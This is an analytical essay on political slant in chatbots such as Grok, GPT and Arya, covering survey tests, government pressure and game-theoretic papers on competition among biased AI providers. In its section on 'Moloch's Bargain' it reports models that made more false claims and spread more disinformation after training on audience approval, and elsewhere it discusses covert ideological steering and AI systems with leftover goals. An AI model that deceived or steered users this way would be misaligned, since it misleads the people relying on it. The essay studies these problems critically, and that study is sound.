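To check whether the rest of Grok's politics had moved too, The New York Times put 41 political questions to a version from May and several from July. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk could evidently change the answers he had singled out, but Grok's other answers shifted unevenly. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the changes. A new system prompt would more easily explain the overnight changes.

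Later results depend on the test. PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, gave Grok sample ballots in November 2025 and complained that it recommended voting Democratic. Grok advised voting yes on Proposition 50, a California measure to redraw congressional districts.

| Date | Source | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2025 | *AI’s Political Architecture* | Americans rated its answers the most left-leaning |
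| Autumn 2025 | Brookings, Political Compass Test | Further right than in 2024 |
| Autumn 2025 | Brookings, Pew quiz | "Establishment liberal", on the left |
| November 2025 | PJ Media | Recommended Democratic votes |
| May 2026 | News Times | Its biased answers leaned mostly right |
| June 2026 | Schaul | Slightly more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones |
| October 2026 | Bot Mutiny | Chose Republicans in 92% of answers |

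The later results are further right on the whole, which would fit continued intervention by xAI. But each test asked different questions, so the table is only weak evidence of a trend.

At least one competitor, Meta, paid attention to Grok's politics. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left, and that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3. This is a rare case of a company comparing its model's slant with a rival's. It is unclear whether Meta hoped to impress users or the new administration.

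### Chatbots sold on their politics

Gab, a right-wing social media site, sells a more explicitly conservative alternative, Arya, which it says it built with "Christian values and conservative principles". Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025, and Arya's answers were the most conservative. Arya rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot refused to rate the parties or gave both 50.

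Arya was also inconsistent. Brookings asked it each question three times, and its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions. It sometimes garbled the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

In Schaul's test in June 2026, half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. This result may differ from Brookings' because the two tests accessed Arya differently. Brookings used Gab's paid chatbot. Schaul used the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, and added a system prompt about length and reading level. If Gab relies on a system prompt to make Arya conservative, Schaul may have tested the model without it. A company of Gab's size probably built Arya from another developer's model, which would have had its own leanings.

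Schaul also writes that Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones, which is hard to reconcile with his other figure. If 15 of 30 answers leaned left, no whole number of right-leaning answers gives a ratio of 12 to 1. A difference of 12 answers would fit, with 15 leaning left and 3 leaning right.

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, changed its chatbot's sources. The chatbot, Truth Search, runs on Perplexity, an AI search service. In Brookings's test, it cited the same handful of conservative outlets in every answer, and many of the articles had little to do with the subject. Truth Search still scored as liberal on one quiz and as "outsider left" on the other.

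Both companies had clear commercial and political reasons to offer a different political slant, but neither did so reliably. A conservative who chose either product for its values could still have got a left-leaning answer.

### The Washington Post's open questions

Schaul's test covered six models, and Business Today reports the full split of answers for four of them. DeepSeek's two-sided share is calculated by subtracting its one-sided answers from the total. The Decoder reports only the left-leaning share for Arya.

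| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% | 63 points |
| Arya | 50% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

Grok and Gemini have the same average slant, but Grok took a side in almost three quarters of its answers, and those were split almost evenly between left and right. With about 30 questions, Grok's percentages correspond to 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones. If one of the 12 had leaned right instead, the two sides would have tied, so the widely repeated finding that even Grok leans left is very fragile for this version of the model.

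The large gaps are more reliable. Schaul asked each question five times and had another AI model sort the answers. The model's sorting matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. But repeating the questions cannot show that these 30 represent politics as a whole.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit may well have affected Claude, but Gemini usually gave both sides within the same limit, so the limit cannot explain all of the difference between companies.

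### Convovo's forced choices

Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. That figure adds little to the headline result, because the shares in that result meant the models could have agreed in only about 5% to 11% of races.

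A forced choice shows the direction of a lean but not its strength. A model at −0.5 on the left–right scale and a model at −4 might both pick the Democrat every time. The two models could therefore be much closer together than 97% and 92% suggest.

Neither model followed local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. American newspapers, by contrast, tend to match their readers' politics.

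Both models searched the web before answering, but GPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok was also more likely to search for both candidates, and GPT sometimes did not search for the Republican at all. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%.

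TechCrunch, which first reported the study, asked Parikh to repeat it without web search in 30 races. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 races, picked the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and what it finds.

The conclusion about GPT seems sound, at least for forced choices, but the one about Grok is less certain. Without search, Grok may have declined because it lacked information about the candidates, which would leave its underlying preference unknown. Grok also generates its own search terms, so a preference in its weights could affect the results by shaping the search. And every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers could not read or remove. This input could have included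 political instructions from xAI that guided the searches, but it could just as well have been a routine description of Grok's tools.

OpenAI replied that the study "tested a developer API with a prompt explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation" and didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse to choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports Parikh's response that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. He also expects the leanings to appear in less direct conversations, such as those about which issues matter most.

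### What ordinary users of ChatGPT saw

A study from a Princeton research centre supports OpenAI on the main point. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts in the last days before the vote. They asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

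With memory on, the emphasis of the answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, the answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's side than the answer without memory 19% of the time, and at least one point further away 14% of the time. This effect is much weaker than the pandering that researchers found with simulated users. The figures are preliminary, and the study measures how memory changes ChatGPT's answers, not which way ChatGPT leans overall.

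The Washington Post and Convovo tests also gave more similar results for OpenAI than their headlines suggest. Both found that its models leaned strongly left through the API, in tests four months and one model generation apart. Only Grok's results need much explanation.

| | The Washington Post, June 2026 | Convovo, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What to do about a policy | Which candidate to choose |
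| Two-sided answers | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Access | API | API |
| Web search | Not mentioned | On, then off for 30 races |
| Grok version | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Grok's result | Nearly even | Republicans in 92% |

Replacing open questions with forced choices can turn a slight lean into a lopsided result, but Grok 4.3 had no clear lean to the right to magnify. xAI may have changed the model between versions, or web search may have pushed its answers to the right. Grok 4.7 never chose a Republican when the test was rerun without search, which favours the second explanation. Asking Grok 4.7 Schaul's questions with search on and off would distinguish between these explanations.

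### Where a conversation takes the user

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times measured how users' opinions move over a conversation with a chatbot, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Chatbots discussed 61 political topics from a large American survey with simulated users, half of whom had political backgrounds based on real people. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

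Gemini's result is surprising because it gave both sides far more often than GPT in the Washington Post test. An answer can present both sides and still move the reader toward one, perhaps by arguing that side better. Counting the sides an answer presents may therefore exaggerate how much Gemini differs from its rivals.

The nudges also moderated extreme views. A chatbot that pulls everyone towards 1 on the left–right scale moves a user at 4 leftward and a user at 0 rightward. Burn-Murdoch suggests that competition may contribute to this moderation, because AI companies compete to sell accurate and objective tools while social networks compete for attention. This is plausible for business customers, but his analysis doesn't test it because it has no comparison with companies under less competition. Simulated users may also be easier to persuade than real ones.

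### Models outside American politics

Almost all of these tests use American questions. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes an exception, based on a Danish voting guide from the 2022 general election. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues found that all the chatbots they tested, including the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, were at the centre or to its left. It seems unlikely that several American companies each decided where their model should stand in Danish politics, and similar training data is a simpler explanation.

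*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, emphasises the differences between models. The researchers asked models from several regions to describe thousands of political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Because they did not ask for political opinions, a model's policy of refusing to give them would not hide a slant. Western and non-Western models favoured different kinds of figures, and a model's ratings changed with the language of the prompt. Western models also differed from one another on subjects such as inclusion and inequality.

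The title claims more than this method can establish. A Chinese company's model is trained on more Chinese text, is subject to Chinese law and has Chinese owners, and any of these could produce the difference. The text seems to be at least part of the cause, since the same model, with the same owner, gave different ratings in different languages.

### Pressure from governments

In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It covers only the models that federal agencies buy, which must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings points out that the order counts a broad set of ideas as ideological bias, including "transgenderism" and "systemic racism". In its December 2025 procurement guidance, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into contracts.

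The government's treatment of Grok suggests that it has not applied the standard strictly. In early July 2025, Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". That September, the federal purchasing agency agreed to offer it to every department for 42 cents. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reports that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found it met the guidelines. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025) argues that the purchase broke the order. Branch works for Public Citizen, one of the groups that campaigned against the deal, but he quotes the White House science adviser, who had agreed in the Senate that behaviour like Grok's was the kind the order sought to prevent.

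The order may have encouraged companies to measure bias. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that OpenAI published its test of about 500 questions a few months after the order. But Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right in mainstream chatbots by late 2025, and OpenAI's model still gave mostly one-sided left-leaning answers in June 2026.

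A second measure would apply to consumer products. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as possible deception of users. The FTC took comments until the end of July, and Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* still described the policy as a proposal in mid-September.

The FTC's proposed policy statement concerns deliberate choices, so it could cover a line in a system prompt but probably not an unintended slant picked up from web text. According to The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, a company might also have to disclose that it makes its chatbot avoid controversial topics. Gab, which advertises Arya's values, would face less risk than a company that promised neutrality and secretly trained its model to favour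 one side. The policy could therefore push large providers towards neutral answers while leaving room for openly partisan ones.

The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* objects that the Trump administration would get to decide what counts as ideological. Companies may also respond to political pressure without a formal rule. Meta and Apple both signed agreements in 2026 to use material from Newsmax, a conservative outlet, in their AI answers. Apple signed months after the FTC's chairman warned it about reports that its news service suppressed right-wing sources. Apple has not explained the choice, and both companies also signed up mainstream outlets. They could simply want conservative customers. The effect on their answers is also uncertain, because Truth Search cited conservative outlets and still scored as liberal.

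China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, they have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power or national unity. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how companies should test for forbidden content. However much Chinese companies compete, these rules can make their models similar to each other and different from American ones on subjects such as dissidents.

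The rules don't seem to fully cover other subjects. For example, DeepSeek's answer in the Washington Post test was against the death penalty, which China uses and most Americans support.

### Which account fits best

DeepSeek's answer is hard to explain except by shared influences, either common training text or the distillation of American models. In the Washington Post test, models other than Grok and Arya gave about 63 one-sided answers, and 60 of them leaned left. The companies have different owners, customers and governments, so the most likely reason their models lean the same way is a common source.

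GPT-5.5 took a side in 83% of its answers and Gemini in 7%. Google and OpenAI train on much of the same public text and state similar aims, so the difference probably comes from post-training or instructions. Google may have been especially careful because critics had earlier accused it of a "woke" agenda over Gemini's historically inaccurate images of Nazis and America's founders.

Owners' wishes best explain Grok's departures from the common pattern. Musk announced some of the changes, and Grok's answers then changed as he had said they would. Owners' wishes explain OpenAI's results poorly, and a slant can last for years without anyone at the top of a company wanting it. OpenAI's president gave $12.5 million to Trump's political fund, according to The New Republic, and Altman has supported more Republicans in recent years, yet the company's model chose Democrats almost every time.

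Political pressure clearly affects models' answers in China. In the United States its effects are harder to find, although companies have responded with tests and new sources. The pressure continues there. After the midterms, Vice President JD Vance accused nearly all AI developers except Musk of building their progressive views into their models, and asked Congress to act.

Users' tastes are the weakest explanation for the slant. Hall, whose survey with Westwood and Grimmer found a preference for neutral answers, told Schaul that he had therefore expected other models to have caught up with Gemini by now. They hadn't, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that their makers were losing few customers over politics.

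## Whether competition among biased providers protects users

Even if few people leave a chatbot over its politics, competition could protect users if rival companies' biases offset one another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competing providers that are all biased can serve a user almost as well as one provider that wants exactly what she wants. The proof requires the biases to differ in a particular way, so competition could also remove this protection by making providers alike.

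### The premises

In the model, a user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, and the best choice depends on facts she only partly knows. Several providers know more than she does, and each has preferences about what she does. The game has three steps:

1. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse. This represents the release of a model with fixed weights.
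2. The user learns all the rules and works out the best way to question the models and use their answers.
3. She acts, and everyone gets a payoff that depends on her action and the facts.

The providers compete in that each chooses its rule in light of the others' rules. But a provider gains only when the user does something it likes, and earns nothing from being popular. This describes a drug company or a political campaign better than a company that depends on subscriptions.

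The last premise concerns the preferences themselves. For every action a and every state of the facts y:

|w₁·U₁(a, y) + … + w_k·U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the value of the outcome to the user, and U₁ to U_k are its values to the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w are never negative and sum to 1. The constant c can be any number, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which one is best. The error ε is the largest remaining gap. In words, some weighted average of the providers' preferences must come close to the user's. The set of all such averages is the convex hull. No single provider has to share the user's aims, and nobody has to know the weights.

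Suppose views lie on a left–right scale, and a provider's payoff falls with the squared distance between its own position and the view the user ends up with. A weighted average of the providers' preferences is then the same, up to a constant, as the preference of one provider at their weighted average position, so the hull covers every position between the leftmost and rightmost providers. Providers at −4, −3 and −2 can represent any user between −4 and −2, but not a user at 0. Providers at −1, 0 and 1 can represent a user at 0 even though they hardly differ. The premise therefore requires providers on both sides of the user, and large differences between providers don't help if they are all on one side.

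### Two drugs and two kinds of bias

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models whose makers want patients to recover but also want to sell their own drugs. The numbers here are invented. Drug A is better for 60% of patients and drug B for the other 40%. The right drug is worth 0.6 to a patient and the wrong one 0.5. Each company gets an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient who needs drug B, the payoffs are:

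| Whose payoff | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Maker of A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Maker of B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The maker of A would rather sell this patient the wrong drug. But the average of the makers' payoffs is 0.1 above the patient's payoff for each drug, so setting c to −0.1 matches the patient's preferences exactly, and ε is zero.

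Suppose the doctor can't tell from either model's answers which patients need which drug. She would prescribe A to everyone, because it suits most patients. The maker of B can gain by making its model's answers truthful, since its payoff from each patient who needs B rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Whenever the doctor prescribes the wrong drug, one of the companies has a reason to correct her, so in every equilibrium she learns what each patient needs.

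Suppose both companies get the extra 0.2 from drug A. For the same patient, both then have payoffs of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. Because these payoffs are identical, A stays ahead in any weighted average of them, whatever constant is added. If both models give no information, neither company gains by changing what its own model does, and 40% of patients get the wrong drug. The smallest possible ε is now 0.1, half the bias. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 that any patient can lose by getting the wrong drug. The guarantee would be the same for a single company with this bias, so the second company adds no protection.

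A good outcome is still possible when the companies share a bias. If both models tell the whole truth, neither company can mislead the doctor by changing its model alone, because she can rely on the other model, so this is also an equilibrium. A shared bias therefore allows both good and bad equilibria, while opposite biases allow only good ones.

Even opposite biases protect patients only in the choice between the two drugs. Some patients might do best with rest, but the companies' average adds 0.1 to each drug and nothing to rest, which no company sells. A patient who would do better with rest by less than 0.1 may therefore be given a drug.

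The same reasoning can sort the biases that chatbots might have:

| Bias | Who shares it | Expected effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the provider's own products | Each provider has a different one | Cancels if every relevant maker competes |
| Towards asking an AI instead of a person | Probably all providers | Does not cancel |
| Towards the political lean of common web text | Most providers | Cancels only if a provider leans the other way |
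| Random errors in training | Nobody, if errors are independent | Shrinks as providers are added |

A conservative user's protection may therefore depend heavily on whether at least one major provider, such as xAI, really wants to move users to the right. Competition might have no effect on a slant that no company intended, because a company that gains nothing from the slant has no reason to adjust its model when a rival does. Collina and colleagues suggest that the players could also be the AI systems themselves, with goals their developers failed to remove, but this would apply only if the systems pursued those goals strategically.

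### The three results

The first theorem covers a user who talks to every model, and it assumes that a perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the conversation rule that is best for the user, so the weighted average of the providers' gains from switching cannot be positive. That average nearly equals the user's own gain from the switch, so she must already be within 2ε of the best outcome.

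The second theorem allows for a less rational user. She honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation, then picks better actions more often than worse ones, but doesn't always pick the best. The theorem also assumes that her information and the models' information are largely substitutes, so learning one makes the other less useful. Her loss is at most 2ε plus one term for what she fails to learn and another for her imperfect choices.

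These extra terms are large. Even for a choice between two actions, the conversation would need more than 10²¹ rounds for the formula to guarantee that they add up to no more than 0.3. Real conversations may work much better than this worst case, but the theorem cannot show that they do.

In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the models and uses only the one that serves her best. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider could offer, this time with no assumption about how much she could learn from it. If she were doing worse, any provider could win her over by offering a better model, and at least one would gain from doing so. This result fits the market best, since most people and many firms use one main provider.

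All three theorems require providers to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The lawyers' preferences add up exactly to the judge's, so their biases cancel, but each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that two thirds are guilty will convict everyone. The defence lawyer reports all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. An "innocent" report is then right only half the time, but the judge acquits when the odds are even, so she acquits all of these defendants. She reaches the right verdict in two thirds of cases, no more often than if she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone. If the prosecutor knew what the defence was doing, he would reveal which of the defendants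 reported as innocent were guilty.

The theory requires the providers' aims to differ, but in the best equilibrium they could all release equally truthful models that give the same answers. Identical models could therefore mean either that competition had worked perfectly or that every provider had the same bias. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the answers with the facts or with what users want.

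### Tests of the convex hull

Collina and colleagues tested whether a good weighted average is likely to exist. In one test, the user was represented by GPT-4.1 mini's scores for 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense. A language model then reworded the prompt 100 times, and each version represented a provider. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. When average film ratings from real people represented the user, the reduction was 71% or 75%, depending on whether the weights had to sum to 1. A plain average did much worse than the weighted combination, and on films it did worse than the best single provider.

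A third test compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with Americans' answers. For 50 randomly chosen respondents to each of four surveys, the best combination of models was again closer to the person's answers than any single model.

A combination that includes the best single model can hardly fit worse than that model, but the researchers also checked the fit on held-back questions, so the improvement is probably real. Its relevance to rival companies is less certain. In the first two tests, the 100 providers were one model with different prompts, and their errors may be spread more evenly around the target than those of separate companies' models. The tests also measured average error, while the theorems limit the worst error. A model's survey answers also may not match what its maker wants users to do.

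The researchers then simulated markets of up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, and adding a second provider usually raised it significantly. These simulations check the theory's arithmetic, but the simulated players knew one another's payoffs perfectly.

If providers all aim at the user's preferences and miss at random, a formula in the same paper gives a number of providers sufficient to keep the error within a chosen limit. With two actions and two possible states of the facts, 254 providers are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the chatbot market has only about five sizeable providers. The formula also assumes that providers' errors are independent, and errors from shared training text would remain however many providers joined.

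### Whether users can compare, and whether providers could collude

In the theory, the user knows how each model converses and how well she would fare with it. A hospital could approximate this knowledge by testing several models on past cases before buying one, but someone who wants advice on how to vote has no past cases to test. If people choose models by how pleasant the answers feel, providers will compete to please them, although there is only weak evidence that users want more flattery than they already get.

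The providers' commitment is also doubtful, because system prompts are easy to change and what a user learned about a chatbot last month may no longer hold. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that systems which keep changing would need a different theory, and that equilibria of such games are hard to compute even in simpler settings.

In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own rule alone, but two providers might still gain by acting together. In the drug example with equal and opposite biases, if B's model stayed silent, the maker of A would gain 0.1 from each patient who needs B and the maker of B would lose 0.3, so no payment could satisfy both. If A's maker instead got an extra 0.4 from its own drug and B's maker only 0.1, A's maker would gain 0.3 from the silence and B's maker would lose 0.2. A payment of 0.25 to B's maker would then leave both companies better off, and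 the patients would get the wrong drug. Without such a deal, the guarantee would still hold, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A merger of the two companies would have the same effect as the payment.

### Many users and personalised models

The theory so far covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different preferences. It compares providers that can offer each user a different model with providers that must offer everyone the same one, as when a provider publishes a model's weights.

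Two conditions replace the original premise. Each provider's payoff must split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's preferences must be close to a weighted sum, across providers, of the parts that depend on her action. With personalised models, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider, because a provider can win over one badly served user without changing what anyone else gets.

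This protection can fail completely if each company offers everyone the same model. These numbers fit the researchers' example. Ann and Ben must each pick one of ten investments or leave their money in the bank. The one good investment is worth 0.9 and the bank 0.1. A random guess is worth 0.09 on average, so an uninformed person chooses the bank. Company 1 gets ⅓ if Ann picks the good investment and ⅔ if Ben stays with the bank. Company 2 gets ⅓ if Ben picks the good investment and ⅔ if Ann stays with the bank.

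| What the users learn | Ann and Ben each get | Each company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | ⅔ |
| Which investment is good | 0.9 | ⅓ |

If each company must tell both users the same thing, it prefers to tell them nothing, and neither company gains by changing alone. If the companies can personalise what they say, Company 1 informs Ann and Company 2 informs Ben. Each does this for its own benefit, but as in a prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with a payoff of ⅓ instead of ⅔. The users gain more in total than the companies lose.

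New users can cause a similar problem when a provider offers everyone the same model. To keep one newcomer uninformed, the provider can end up withholding information from everybody. In a personalised market, existing users keep their guarantee even when someone with very different preferences arrives.

Collina and colleagues do find a stricter condition under which a single public model works. Each provider's own payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, and providers must be able to reveal everything they know. In tests on the opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, this condition fitted 30–40% less well than the one for personalised models. The guarantee also weakens when no provider puts much weight on a particular user. With the best single model, the guarantee for the worst-covered group allowed a loss of at least 14 times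 the error, so an error of 0.1 would allow a loss of at least 1.4 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more providers greatly improved coverage.

The same surveys suggest that, among ideological groups, very conservative people would get the least protection. Combinations of models consistently matched them worst, as one would expect if most models lean left. Across all the ways the researchers divided people, the error for the worst-matched group was typically 5–20% above average.

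The guarantee covers only information that all the relevant providers have. If only one drug company knows about a side effect of its drug, no rival can reveal it, so it may stay hidden despite competition.

Personalisation also has a drawback that the theory leaves out, because the theory assumes that every user compares all the providers. In practice, most people have only one chatbot app. Suppose a provider earns $5 from each of 100 users, and $1 more from each user it gives biased advice. Only 20 of them compare providers, and those 20 will leave if they get biased advice. Giving everyone biased advice would gain the provider $80 from the users who stay and lose it $100 from those who leave, so it earns more by giving everyone unbiased advice. But if it can tell which users compare providers, personalisation lets it give biased advice to only the other 80, which gains it $80 without losing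 any users.

| Provider's policy | Income |
|---|---|
| Honest advice to everyone | 100 × $5 = $500 |
| Biased advice to everyone | 80 × $6 = $480 |
| Honest advice only to those who compare | 20 × $5 + 80 × $6 = $580 |

If 20 of 100 users are careful, a provider that gives everyone the same model stays honest, so the careful users protect the other 80. A provider that can identify the careful users has no reason to be honest with the rest. Personalisation therefore helps users who can judge what they are getting and may expose the others to dishonesty. Egorov and Sonin reached a similar conclusion about trusting users and flattery in their theory of political advice.

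### When audiences reward deception

If audiences misjudge what serves them, competition for their approval could even make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 separate test items.

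GPT-4o mini played 20 different personas, who each read two messages about the same item and chose one. In one method, the researchers trained the message-writing model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's stated reasons. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the source material for harmful content. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

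The second method usually won more of the audience. After this training, the audience chose Llama over its untrained version about 56% of the time in sales and 55% in elections, up from 50%. Qwen's share rose to about 58% on social media but barely changed in sales. The table shows how often the checks found each problem before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
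|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78.

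The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger by giving relative increases. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Two of the three headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run that produced that gain. It also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's figures for disinformation and populism.

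Some of the findings are not robust. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's misrepresentation rose in the main test even though its sales hardly improved, so it is unclear whether the false claims won customers. Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it does not show that people would accept the false claims if they could check them.

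The experiment also involves less competition than its name suggests. During training, both messages in a pair came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its chatbot on users' approval could get the same result. Competition would make the problem worse only if it pushed companies to rely more on approval. In that case, all of them might acquire the same bias towards appealing falsehoods, which no weighted average of their values could cancel.

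### When every provider makes the same mistake

Shared errors can hurt users even if no provider has a hidden aim. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same system, or systems with common parts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In 2021, they showed that each decision-maker may do best by adopting a shared scoring rule, while their common failures leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would.

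Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Only 0.8% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the employers all switch to one system that wrongly rejects 15%, each makes fewer mistakes, but 15% of qualified applicants are now rejected by all three. Similarly, asking three chatbots about a medical symptom gives less protection against a wrong answer if the chatbots make the same mistakes.

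*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) used standard datasets to test whether systems built from shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Building on the same pre-trained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. This suggests that having separate chatbot companies may not be enough to protect users if the companies train their models on the same text, but that post-training could restore some independence. However, the tests predate today's chatbots and covered decisions such as classifications rather than open conversation.

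Monoculture is not always harmful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes work by Peng and Garg in which a shared system helps applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for high-risk people. Variety can also come with more errors, as in Grok's answers about the news.

### Safety commitments

The theories above are about protecting users' own interests, not the people users might harm. A provider that perfectly served its users would help one who wanted to carry out a cyberattack. Protection for other people has to come from law or from limits that companies set themselves, and competition can lead companies to tighten or loosen those limits.

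In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

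In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which the company committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment.

In the first case, rivalry weakened a commitment, and in the second, one company's commitment led its main competitor to make a similar one. The most likely reason for the difference is that pausing puts a company at a greater disadvantage than accepting outside evaluators does. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so a pledge to pause becomes harder to keep as the race gets closer. Outside evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing problems, but development can continue, and the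 disadvantage shrinks once a rival accepts them too.

The evidence that competition was the cause is stronger for Anthropic's decision than for Altman's pledge, because Anthropic's new policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead. Altman may have wanted to match a popular promise, to head off regulation, or to have the evaluators. OpenAI's pledge was only a promise when he made it, as Anthropic's pledge to pause had been.
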